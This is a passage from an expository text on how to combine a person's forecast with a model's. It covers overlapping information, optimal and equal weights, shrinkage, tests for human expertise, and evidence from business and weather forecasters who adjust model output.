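People can also misjudge their own evidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants responded about as much as they should to the AI's predictions but trusted their own information too much. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from errors in updating their beliefs. A researcher who has correctly identified a private fact should therefore still question how much weight it deserves, including whether the leaders' agreement justifies a factor of 3.5.

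### How much overlap is too much?

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when an AI's help harms a person who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own. In the paper's theory, the person and the AI have each seen some of a pool of equally informative clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person has also seen. The person knows how reliable their own judgment and the AI's are, but treats the two as independent and so counts every shared clue twice.

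Suppose a forecaster has nine clues, plus background knowledge worth one more, and a model has four clues. The forecaster sees the model's forecast but not its individual clues. The table shows what the theory's equations give for this case, scaled so that the forecaster's average squared error without the model is 100.

| Model's clues the forecaster already has | Error if the forecaster ignores the overlap | Error if the forecaster allows for it |
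|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 71 | 71 |
| 2 of 4 | 92 | 90 |
| 3 of 4 | 102 | 97 |
| 4 of 4 | 112 | 100 |

When the forecaster and the model share three clues, the model still contains information the forecaster lacks, but the forecaster does worse with the model than without it. In this set-up, ignoring the overlap makes the forecast worse only if the forecaster already has more than half of the model's clues.

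A better model can make up for the double counting. If the overlap stays at three-quarters but the model has eight clues instead of four, the forecaster's error falls to 93. The model's own error would be 111, so the two together do better than either alone. With twelve clues, the forecaster's error falls to 83, but the model's own error would be 77, so the forecaster would do better to adopt the model's number. Amin and colleagues find that when the overlap is very high, a person helped by the AI is never the best option. As the AI improves, the best choice moves directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

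They also argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI systems improve, as long as the systems keep using the same kinds of sources. A new source, such as a sensor or a type of record that the AI could not use before, would change the overlap.

Nobody can count the clues behind a political forecast, so the theory gives researchers no exact threshold. But it does suggest that they review the model's inputs as well as their own reasons. If a researcher had already considered nearly all of those inputs, the model's agreement with their forecast should add very little to their confidence.

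### Why the forecasts alone cannot reveal the overlap

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives an example in which one doctor looks at a patient's MRI scan and another at the patient's blood test. Each says there is a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. If 80% of such patients are healthy to begin with, each test has raised the odds from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. Provided the tests are separate evidence, together they give odds of 4 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 20.25, or 95%. If both doctors had looked only at the same scan and read it the same way, the answer would still be 90%. The doctors' forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those forecasts can give the right answer in both.

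The difference can be much larger. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A positive result from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both are positive, the chance rises to 83.1% if their evidence is independent, but stays at 6.5% if the AI only repeats what the doctor has already seen.

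*Did You See What I Saw?* reports experiments on a similar problem. Participants choose one of two information sources, forecast a company's earnings and then see the forecast of another, randomly chosen participant. The other participant's forecast adds little if it is based on the same source, but may add a lot if it is based on the other one.

Averages cannot solve the problem. Satopää proves that if forecasts are calibrated, a rule that always lands strictly between the highest and lowest of them cannot make full use of the information behind them in practice. To see why, suppose two people forecast how far sales will depart from their usual level. Both know something that adds s to the forecast. One also has private information that adds a, and the other has private information that adds b. If the three pieces of information are separate, then:

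- The two forecasts are s + a and s + b.
- The best combined forecast is s + a + b.
- The average is s + a/2 + b/2, which gives the private information only half its proper effect.
- The sum is 2s + a + b, which counts the shared information twice.

Multiplying the average by 1.5 gives 1.5s + 0.75a + 0.75b, which makes the shared part, s, too large and leaves the private parts, a and b, too small. An average works well when forecasters rely on nearly the same information, because there is little private information to underweight.

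A weighted average of two calibrated probabilities always wastes information unless one forecaster knows everything the other knows, according to earlier work by Dawid and colleagues that Satopää cites. In that case, as in the bill example where 60% was the right answer, the better-informed forecast should get all the weight. The proof assumes that forecasters use their information accurately, which people working by intuition often fail to do. The result is consistent with the finding that averages usually beat the typical individual forecast, because an average can reduce noise even when it wastes information.

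The missing information has to come from somewhere other than the two numbers. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, gets it by asking each member of a panel for a second answer, a prediction of what the other members will say on average. People with private information expect the others to stay closer to what everyone knows. The gap between the two answers therefore indicates which way the private information points. Rilling's formula is:

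final estimate = 3 × average forecast − 2 × average prediction of others' forecasts

If the panel's average forecast is 60 and its members expect an average of 55, the final estimate is 180 − 110 = 70. The formula was more accurate than the simple average on data from all twelve experiments, and significantly so in ten. For calorie estimates, it reduced the typical error (the root mean squared error) from 419 to 382. The method is designed for large panels, so it will not work for one researcher and one model. It also depends on people knowing which of their information is private, which Rilling accepts they cannot do perfectly.

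### Testing whether you know something the model does not

A record of past forecasts offers a more objective test. An expert can have useful private information and still be less accurate than an algorithm, so comparing their average scores will not reveal it. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome depends on two facts. The algorithm uses only one of them but measures its effect precisely. The expert sees both, but notices only whether each is favourable or unfavourable, and makes random errors. The algorithm can easily be more accurate, even though the expert has information that the algorithm could never learn from its data.

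Their test works in four steps:

1. Find pairs of past cases that look identical, or nearly so, to the algorithm.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two forecasts.
3. Calculate the expert's total error after the swaps, and repeat the process many times.
4. Compare these totals with the expert's actual error.

If the expert knows nothing beyond the algorithm's data, swapping the expert's forecasts between cases with identical data should leave them about as accurate as before. If the original forecasts are more accurate than nearly all the swapped versions, the expert must have distinguished between cases with identical data.

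Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each one. A standard risk score for these patients uses nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers checked which patients later needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or returned after being sent home. The doctors admitted 86% of all patients, including 99% of those who had one of these outcomes, but only 55% of their decisions were right. Admitting only patients with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time and still included 97% of those who had one of these outcomes.

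The doctors nevertheless passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. In the other 956, the swap made no difference because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the doctors had been guessing within pairs, the 44 pairs where the swap mattered should have split about evenly between added and removed errors. The doctors may have used facts that the score leaves out, such as whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

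So the doctors knew something useful, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. The test does not identify what they knew. It also compares them only with algorithms that use the same nine facts, and an algorithm that also had the patients' medication records might capture what the doctors knew. The test is harder to run when a model uses many variables, because few cases will match closely. The result is also harder to interpret when the expert's decision can change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose decisions to help particular students are meant to affect how those students do.

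A rougher version of this test needs only the model's probabilities, the outcomes, and estimates that the researcher wrote down before seeing the model's. Suppose the model gave about 30% to each of 40 past bills, and 12 of them passed. The researcher splits the bills into the 20 they had rated most likely to pass and the 20 they had rated least likely. If 9 of the first 20 passed and 3 of the second 20, the researcher's estimates probably contained information that the model's did not. By chance alone, at least 9 of the 12 bills that passed would be in the top half only about 4% of the time.

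The same comparison can show where to use the expert. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) sort cases into groups within which no available algorithm can usefully predict the outcome. Within each group, they fit a simple regression of the outcome on the expert's forecast. They give the expert's forecasts weight only in groups where those forecasts correlate with the outcomes.

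They also prove that in a group the algorithms cannot separate at all, the expert's forecasts reduce the average squared error by at least four times the square of their covariance with the outcome. Coding the researcher's forecasts for the 40 bills as 1 for the top half and 0 for the bottom half gives a covariance of 0.075, so the minimum gain is 4 × 0.075² = 0.0225. The actual gain is the same. Forecasting 30% for every bill gives an average squared error of 0.21, and forecasting 45% for the top half and 15% for the bottom half reduces it to 0.1875. The gain would probably be smaller on new bills, because these percentages come from the same 40 bills used to measure it.

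In a test on chest X-rays, Alur and colleagues found that doctors' judgments improved the algorithms' predictions for a subset of nearly 30% of patients, although the doctors were no more accurate than the algorithms on average. The researchers could identify these patients in advance. A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), argues that someone deciding whether to automate a task should therefore ask whether human judgment can improve the best algorithm they can realistically use, not only which is more accurate.

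A political forecaster may need years to collect 40 resolved questions on which a model gave similar probabilities. Grouping questions more broadly, such as all those the model put between 20% and 40%, provides more cases sooner. But the forecaster may then get credit for saying that a bill the model gave a 40% chance of passing is more likely to pass than one it gave a 20% chance, which the model had already predicted.

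## Choosing how much weight each forecast gets

If a researcher's past estimates distinguished bills that passed from bills that failed, among bills the model rated alike, the researcher has information that the model lacks. But that record isn't enough to determine how far to move from the model's 30% chance that a new bill will pass towards the researcher's 60%. A researcher who can list the private facts behind the 60% can adjust the model's forecast for them directly. Often, though, researchers can't list the facts behind an intuition, and then they need to choose how much weight to give it.

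Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, thought it unwise to discard the worse of two forecasts, as statisticians and business people usually did, because it nearly always contains useful independent information. It may use facts that the other leaves out, or be based on a different assumption about how the same facts are related. As Clements (2017) recounts, Barnard had shown in 1963 that the simple average of two statistical forecasts of world airline traffic had a smaller error variance than either forecast alone. Bates and Granger let the two weights differ and used past errors to choose them.

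### The best weight for two forecasts

Their formula is easiest to follow for a quantity, such as next month's sales. SMU's *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, derives it for a company that has one forecast from a statistical model and another from its regional sales managers. The derivation assumes that neither forecast is biased, so each is too high about as much as it is too low. Three numbers then matter:

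- m, the model's typical error (the square root of its average squared error).
- h, the human's typical error, measured in the same way.
- r, the error correlation, which is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss together in proportion.

If the human's forecast gets weight w, the error of the combination is w times the human's error plus (1 − w) times the model's. Squaring this and averaging over many forecasts gives:

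combined squared error = w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)rmh

As w changes, this traces a U-shaped curve. The bottom of the curve, where its slope is zero, is at:

w = (m² − rmh) / (m² + h² − 2rmh)

Suppose the model's typical error is 10 and the human's is 15.

| Error correlation (r) | Best weight on the human | Error with the best weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
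| 0.25 | 0.25 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |

The human's errors are 50% larger than the model's, but if the two sets of errors are uncorrelated, the human's forecast should still get almost a third of the weight. This reduces the error from 10 for the model alone to 8.3. At a correlation of 0.5, the human's forecast should get only a seventh of the weight, and combining the forecasts barely helps. Equal weights beat the model alone only if the correlation is below 0.25, and at 0.5 they are clearly worse.

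A less accurate forecaster can therefore improve on the model's forecast more than a more accurate one can. Suppose a colleague has a typical error of 12, better than the researcher's 15, but uses the same data as the model and has an error correlation of 0.8 with it. The best weight for the colleague's forecast is 0.08, and including it lowers the model's error only from 10 to 9.98. Including the researcher's forecast instead lowers the error to 8.3, because the researcher's errors are unrelated to the model's.

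The human's weight reaches zero when r equals m/h, here 10/15. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that, in general, both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the smaller typical error divided by the larger. Above that point the formula gives the human a negative weight. At a correlation of 0.8 the weight is −0.24, so if the model forecasts sales of 100 and the human 120, the best combination is about 95. This makes sense if the human usually makes the same mistakes as the model, but larger, because the human's 120 then suggests that the model's 100 is also too high. But the negative weight depends heavily on an accurate estimate of r. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of work, summarises research in which weights that could not fall below zero were at least as accurate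 and robust as a simple average, and did better than other weights estimated by regression. A researcher who calculates a negative weight should therefore use zero.

If the two forecasters are equally accurate, the best weight for each is one half, however correlated their errors are. The correlation then affects only how much combining the forecasts improves accuracy.

### Calculating a weight from Brier scores

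A forecaster who answers yes-or-no questions can get the same weight without calculating a correlation. The Brier score is an average squared error, so it can take the place of m² and h². The average squared gap between the two forecasts, G, contains the same information as the correlation. The formula becomes:

w = 1/2 + (model's score − human's score) / (2G)

Suppose the model has scored 0.18 on past questions, the researcher has scored 0.19, and their forecasts have typically differed by 20 percentage points. Then G is 0.2² = 0.04, and the best weight for the researcher's forecast is 0.5 − 0.01/0.08 = 0.375. This moves the forecast for the bill from 30% to 41%.

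With the same two scores but a typical gap of only 10 points, G would be 0.01 and the weight would be 0.5 − 0.01/0.02 = 0. Averaging two nearly identical forecasts gains little, so even a small difference in accuracy is enough to justify using only the better one. The researcher's forecast should get some weight if its score is worse than the model's by less than G. A simple average beats the model if the researcher's score is worse by less than half of G.

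The scores must come from estimates that the researcher wrote down before looking at the model. Otherwise G will be too small.

### Half model, half manager

The best-known rule for combining a model with intuition comes from business forecasting. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, examined five situations in which both a statistical model and managers had made predictions. In all five, a combination of the two predicted better than either alone. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. On average, the combination's R² was 0.09, or 16%, higher than that of the better single forecast, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. These figures come from cross-validation, which tests a combination on cases not used to fit it.

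Blattberg and Hoch also assessed the rule in their subtitle, "50% Model + 50% Manager", which needs no fitting. It works well when the manager and the model are about equally accurate, or when their errors have little in common. The second condition may well hold, since managers can know about things that never enter a company's database.

Blattberg and Hoch discuss why their result might differ from those of studies in which formulas beat experts. Part of the reason is that most of the earlier studies compared the expert with the formula instead of combining the two. But Blattberg and Hoch studied only five situations, all in business. Their result supports a weight of one half as a starting point for a forecaster with relevant private information. It is much weaker evidence about how to weight intuition that rests on the model's own inputs.

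### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

Forecasters often do worse with a formula for the best weight than with equal weights, even though the formula might be expected to do better. Equal weights have beaten more elaborate schemes so often that the economists Stock and Watson named the result the "forecast combination puzzle". In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, few methods of forecasting economic growth and unemployment outperformed the simple average.

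The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate m, h and r from past errors, and a short record gives poor estimates. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes theoretical and numerical work in which the estimated weight was often further from the true best weight than one half was.

Claeskens and colleagues show how much error comes from estimating the weight. In the simplest case, where the estimated weight is right on average and unrelated to the current forecasts, estimation adds a squared error equal to the variance of the estimated weight times the average squared gap between the forecasts. Weighting each forecast by one half instead adds the squared distance between one half and the best weight, times the same average squared gap. So equal weights are more accurate whenever the estimate is typically further from the best weight than one half is.

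The length of record needed depends mostly on how different the two forecasters are. The next table keeps the model's typical error at 10 and the correlation at 0.5. It assumes normally distributed errors, no bias and a weight estimated by regression.

| Human's typical error | Best weight on the human | Error with the best weight | Error with equal weights | Past cases needed for an estimated weight to beat equal weights |
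|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.41 | 9.04 | 9.10 | 85 |
| 12 | 0.32 | 9.33 | 9.54 | 25 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 9.82 | 10.90 | 7 |

When the forecasters are close in accuracy, estimating the weights requires a long record, and even then the gain is trivial. Smith and Wallis, whom Claeskens and colleagues quote, found that the difference had "no practical significance" in an economic example. When one forecaster is much worse, a handful of cases is enough to show that equal weights are a mistake. But in the last row, the combination with estimated weights needs 30 cases before it can be expected to beat the model alone, whose error is 10. A forecaster in that position with ten cases should drop the equal weights and follow the model.

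Yes-or-no questions need longer records because each outcome is so noisy. For the researcher who scored 0.19 against the model's 0.18, the best weight is 0.375. After 40 resolved questions, the estimated weight would typically miss the best one by about 0.33, while a weight of one half misses it by only 0.125. The estimate would need about 280 questions to do better than one half. Few people have forecast that many resolved questions alongside the same model.

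Track records also go out of date. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* cites research by Hendry and Clements in which weights meant to be optimal could do worse than a simple average after a sudden change in the process generating the data. If the researcher refits the regression or a new party takes over the legislature, the old scores may no longer reflect either forecaster's accuracy. Some methods use only recent forecasts for this reason, but Wang and colleagues warn that too short a window makes the weights noisy.

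Good results on past data are weak evidence that one set of weights is better than another. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), standard tests of accuracy generally cannot distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because uncertainty in the underlying forecasts can hide even large differences caused by the weights. If a researcher finds that a weight of 0.2 would have beaten 0.5 over the past year, that is little reason to expect it to do better next year.

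Estimated weights do sometimes win. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in a paper also called *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights on a large collection of data, and two of them beat the simple average. The methods that did best in this line of research ignored the correlation between errors and weighted each forecast by its own accuracy. Bates and Granger had suggested this because correlations are hard to estimate. With two forecasts, the rule is:

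w = m² / (m² + h²)

When the model's typical error is 10 and the human's is 15, the rule gives the human forecast a weight of 0.31. If the true correlation between their errors is 0.5, the combined error is then about 10.1, slightly worse than the model alone but better than the 10.9 from equal weights. The rule gives too much weight to a forecaster whose errors overlap heavily with the model's, so researchers who know they rely on the model's inputs should give their own forecast less weight.

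### Shrinking the estimate towards a default

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between trusting a short record completely and ignoring it. Shrinkage means moving an estimated weight part of the way back towards a default chosen in advance:

final weight = λ × default + (1 − λ) × estimate

The number λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and should fall as the record grows. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses this formula with equal weights as the default, first estimating the best weights and then picking λ from the data. Estimating the weights avoids the bias that equal weights may have, but it introduces estimation error.

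A researcher with one model can set λ by hand by choosing k, the number of past questions the default should count as. If the record contains n questions, then λ = k/(k + n). Wang and colleagues describe a 1986 method by Clemen and Winkler with the same logic, in which a prior guess about the forecasters' errors counts as a stated amount of data.

Suppose the researcher estimates a weight of 0.10 from 40 resolved questions, and the default of one half counts as 100 questions. Then λ is 100/140 = 0.71, and the final weight is 0.39, so the forecast for the bill is 42%. Without shrinkage it would have been 33%. If the same 0.10 had come from 400 questions, the final weight would be 0.18 and the forecast 35%. Counting the default as 100 questions is about right for forecasts like those in the Brier example if the researcher expects the true best weight to differ from one half by about 0.2.

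The default matters as much as λ when the record is short. Many statistical methods shrink weights towards zero. Diebold and Shin proposed "egalitarian" shrinkage, which pulls the weights towards being equal instead, because simple averages have done so well. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) applies their idea to related series that must add up, such as the sales of individual shops and the company's total.

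Zero and one half are both reasonable default weights for a researcher's own forecast when combining it with a model's. Zero suits a model that meets the checklist for following it outright, with a tested record and all the main facts among its inputs. One half amounts to assuming that the researcher and the model are equally accurate, which *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls arguably a plausible default when nobody knows which is better. In the example with 40 questions, a default of zero gives a final weight of 0.03 and a forecast of 31% for the bill, compared with 42% for a default of one half. The researcher should therefore pick the default before calculating either answer.

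### One weight for every question

All these methods produce one weight for all questions, and people seem to do the same naturally. That is a mistake when a forecaster's private information varies from one question to the next. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this habit "naïve advice weighting" in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. It makes people defer to the model too much when their private information is valuable and too little when it isn't.

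To test this, the researchers showed people online an algorithm's predictions of the demand for 20 products and asked them to make their own. Participants did lean towards a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

To see where the loss comes from, suppose the model forecasts 30% and the researcher 60% on a series of bills like this one. On a quarter of them, the researcher has private information that justifies the whole difference, so 60% is right. On the rest, the extra 30 points are noise, and 30% is right.

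| Rule | Cost with a private fact | Cost without one | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 45% (weight 0.5) | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Always 37.5% (weight 0.25) | 0.051 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| 60% with a private fact, 30% without | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The losses are in Brier points, measured from the right forecast. A researcher who fitted a constant weight to a long record of this mixture of bills would arrive at 0.25, which is the best constant weight but the wrong weight for every individual bill. Real private facts are seldom so clear-cut, and researchers will misjudge some of them, so in practice switching between weights reduces the loss by less than it does here.

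Balakrishnan and colleagues tried two remedies. In a second experiment, they showed people which features the algorithm used, which helped participants see when they had something to add and cut prediction error by 25%. The algorithm remained a black box, so a forecaster can benefit from knowing a model's inputs without understanding its calculations. In a third experiment, they steered people away from averaging and had them depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of private information, which cut prediction error by 34%.

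With this remedy, the researcher makes the strike-out list before choosing any weight. If named private facts remain on the list, the researcher can adjust for them and needs no weight. If the list is empty, the intuition should get a low weight by default. Averaging is for the cases in between, where the researcher has reason to think the intuition contains useful information but can't say what or how much.

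A researcher who chooses the weight before seeing the model's output can set two weights instead of one. For example, they can use 0.5 for questions where they can name a private fact whose effect is hard to judge, and 0.1 for all others. They sort each question into its group before looking at the output, and can later check the weights by scoring the groups separately. Splitting 40 questions into two groups leaves very little data in each, so both estimates will need heavy shrinkage.

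The model's confidence can also help determine which questions to leave to it and which to give to people. In the online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its predictions. Most of the value came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the predictions added a negligible amount.

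### When there is no record

Many forecasters have no scored history with their current model, but they can use their scores from similar forecasts. A researcher who has never forecast housing bills may have forecast tax bills or used an earlier version of the regression. The weight that worked in those cases is a better guide than a feeling about the current bill.

The M4 competition, which asked entrants to forecast 100,000 time series, gives some support for borrowing. According to Wang and colleagues, its three most accurate entries all learned from the whole collection instead of treating each series separately. The runner-up described every series by 42 features and learned how much weight to give each of nine standard models based on those features. A simple average of models still came third on the yearly series. One person cannot learn weights this way from 40 questions, but can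 do a crude version by sorting past questions into two or three types and checking in which types their own estimates helped.

Researchers can also take weights from published studies. Blattberg and Hoch's weight of one half applies to managers who know their own market, and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition's weights for machine models apply to crowds of online workers. A borrowed weight is more useful when the forecaster and the question closely resemble those in the study.

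A forecaster can also start with a subjective judgment and revise it as results come in. Wang and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Bunn in 1975, that weights each forecast by the probability that it will be the best. It performs well when there is little past data. Someone who thinks the model and the intuition are equally likely to be closer might start as if each had been closer on five earlier questions. If the intuition is then closer on three of the next ten questions, its weight is (5 + 3)/(10 + 10) = 0.40. *Combination of Forecasts: An Extension* describes another method that uses both subjective and empirical information and doesn't need a long record. In the paper's simulations, this method significantly outperformed existing approaches under many conditions.

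Counting how often each forecast came closer to the outcome works better for quantities than for probabilities. Suppose an event happens one time in ten. Nine times out of ten, a forecaster who always says 0% comes closer than one who always says 10%, but the first forecaster has the worse Brier score, 0.10 against 0.09. For probabilities, starting from a default weight and updating it with Brier scores is safer.

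### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Two people who agree on equal weights can still get different answers, because they can average either the probabilities or the odds. For the bill it hardly matters:

- Averaging the probabilities gives (30% + 60%)/2 = 45%.
- Averaging the odds means multiplying them and taking the square root. The odds are 3/7 = 0.43 and 3/2 = 1.5, their product is 0.643, and its square root is 0.80. Those odds correspond to a probability of 44.5%.

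The second method uses the geometric mean. Adding the two odds and halving them would give 49% for the bill. Doing the same with the odds against the bill would give a 40% chance that it passes, so the answer would depend on how the researcher happened to phrase the question. The geometric mean gives 44.5% either way. With a weight w on the intuition, the general formula is:

combined odds = (model's odds)^(1 − w) × (intuition's odds)^w

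Theory does not settle which average to use. Bordley (1982) developed a general Bayesian approach to combining forecasts and found that it gave Bates and Granger's results in some special cases and a geometric average in others.

The choice of averaging method matters when one forecast is near 0% or 100%. If the model's forecast is 1% and the researcher's is 50%, the average of the probabilities is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9.1%. The geometric mean gives the extreme forecast much more influence. This is appropriate if the model's extreme forecasts have been reliable, for instance if events it put at 1% have happened about once in a hundred times, but dangerous if the model omits a way for the event to happen.

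Averaging probabilities is the more cautious method. The result always scores at least as well as the midpoint of the two forecasts' Brier scores, which averaging odds doesn't guarantee. If the event happens in this example, that midpoint is 0.615, while averaging probabilities (25.5%) scores 0.555 and averaging odds (9.1%) scores 0.826. If the event doesn't happen, averaging odds scores better, 0.008 against 0.065. Averaging odds has the better expected score only if the true chance is below about 17%. A researcher with no track record for the model's extreme forecasts should average the probabilities.

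Both methods always give a figure between the two forecasts, but two separate pieces of evidence may justify a more extreme one. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that when every forecast uses its own information accurately, a weighted average of different forecasts is too close to the base rate, and they propose moving it further away.

The correction should push the average forecast away from the base rate rather than from 50%. In their example, a region gets rain on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have found evidence for rain, so the correction should raise the figure even though it is below 50%. If a quarter of comparable bills pass, the same reasoning would raise the bill's 45% average.

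How far to move the 45% average depends on how much evidence the two forecasts share, as in the earlier calculation with odds. The correction makes the error worse if the researcher's 60% is overconfident, and a researcher with no scored record cannot tell whether it is. They should leave the 45% unchanged until they have enough results to show that their averages fall short.

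## Correcting a model's output and checking whether the correction helped

A researcher who knows that party leaders have agreed to hold a vote on the bill can start from the model's 30% and correct it, without working out a weight for that fact. Companies make corrections like this to sales forecasts for thousands of products every month. They soon find out how much they sold, so their records show how often the corrections help.

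### Four companies and 60,000 forecasts

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, software projected demand for every product from its past sales. Staff then reviewed the projections and changed the ones they thought were wrong, often because of a promotion, a price change or the weather. The food company changed about nine in ten of its forecasts, and the retailer changed about one in ten.

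In three of the four companies, the changes made forecasts modestly more accurate on average. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that changes at the three manufacturers cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the main study, separated the forecasts that staff raised from those they lowered. Errors in the table are percentages of actual sales.

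| Forecasts changed | Number | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers raised forecasts, the median error fell but the mean error rose, because a few very bad changes outweighed the gains from the many ordinary ones. The retailer's upward changes look very bad because its forecasters were often choosing how much stock to hold. They might raise a forecast from 500 units to 550 to avoid running out, so their results are weak evidence about how well people predict demand.

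Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the manufacturers would have gained over 20 points if they had made only downward changes, but this is an average over the lowered forecasts alone. The gain would be about 9 points if it were averaged, like the 3.6 points, over all 7,405 forecasts that the manufacturers changed.

The choice of measure also exaggerates the difference between raising and lowering. A forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100% of actual sales, but one that is too high can miss by any amount. Counting how often a change went in the right direction avoids this problem. For the manufacturers, with "small" meaning below the median size, the counts were:

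| Change | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 55% | 74% |
| Lowered | 63% | 79% |

Downward changes still did better, though by less than the error figures suggest.

### Why small changes and hopeful changes do badly

Large changes take nerve because managers will notice if they go wrong. Fildes and Goodwin suggest this is why forecasters make them only when they have good information. Small changes often come from unreliable information or from a wish to show that someone has reviewed the forecast. Forecasters also invent explanations for random movements in a sales graph and adjust for them. The small upward changes were right only 55% of the time, little better than chance.

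But small changes can't do much damage, and banning them would not have helped these companies. When Fildes and colleagues removed the smaller half of the changes from data they had set aside for testing, accuracy did not generally improve. Large upward changes caused most of the harm, and many small downward ones were useful. The better argument against small changes is that they waste time. The drug company spent about 80 staff hours a month on 17 review meetings. On a yes-or-no question, correcting a forecast that is two percentage points away from the true probability improves the expected Brier score by only 0.02² = 0.0004.

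Upward changes tend to be too optimistic. People planning a promotion expect it to work, and forecasters pick up the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. Of the manufacturers' upward changes, 34% went in the wrong direction and another 32% went in the right direction but too far. For downward changes, the figures were 28% and 25%.

Of the upward changes that followed a wrong-way change, 43% also went the wrong way. If forecasters had sometimes been right to expect a rise in sales and wrong only about the month, upward changes made a month later should have done well.

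Forecasts can stay too optimistic for years even when experts review them. OTexts describes a 2008 analysis which found that the committees that adjust Australia's tourism forecasts were too optimistic about domestic travel. Their published forecasts were still too high compared with data up to 2011.

The likely lesson from the sales data is that people correct too far towards the result they want. A higher forecast for a bill is good news only to those who want it to pass, so a researcher who supports the bill should be most suspicious of reasons to raise the 30%, and an opponent of reasons to lower it.

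### What the pooled data add

Businesses use the term "forecast value added" for the improvement that people's changes make to the software's forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, measured it on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products, though results varied between datasets. Downward changes usually helped, particularly large ones, while upward changes were more likely to reduce accuracy.

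The analysis found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less useful cues. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) gives the example of a large error in the previous forecast. That error may be due only to chance, and if so, adjusting the next forecast in response makes it less accurate.

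A company can correct the changes people make to its software's forecasts. In the pooled analysis, a procedure for removing bias from the changed forecasts made them more accurate. The 2006 study had tried something similar, using regressions to estimate how much of each change to keep. On later data from the manufacturers, this cut the mean error of raised forecasts from 42.5% to 32.9%. The software's unchanged forecasts had an error of 32.3%, so by this measure the regression removed nearly all of the error the upward changes had added, but the corrected forecasts were still no better than the software's.

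Changing the forecasts helped partly because the software was poor. For the retailer, assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's produced smaller errors than the software did. People may be able to improve a good forecast much less.

### Weather forecasters and better models

Weather forecasters have corrected computer models' forecasts for decades, while the models have steadily improved. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues examined the record of a US government centre whose forecasters start from model output and change it.

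Over two decades, the centre's forecasters beat two American models by 20% to 40% at predicting heavy rain (at least an inch in 24 hours) on the first day of the forecast. They beat the stronger European model by 5% to 15%. These percentages compare threat scores, which divide the number of correct predictions of heavy rain by the number of times it was predicted, occurred or both. The forecasters issued their predictions several hours after the models' output became available, so they may have had slightly fresher information.

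The size of the change mattered for maximum temperature forecasts, as it did in business. Small changes to the standard statistical forecast reduced the error by about 5%, and changes of at least 8°F reduced it by about 15%. Unlike the companies' staff, these forecasters improved accuracy even with small changes. They also had years of practice and quick feedback.

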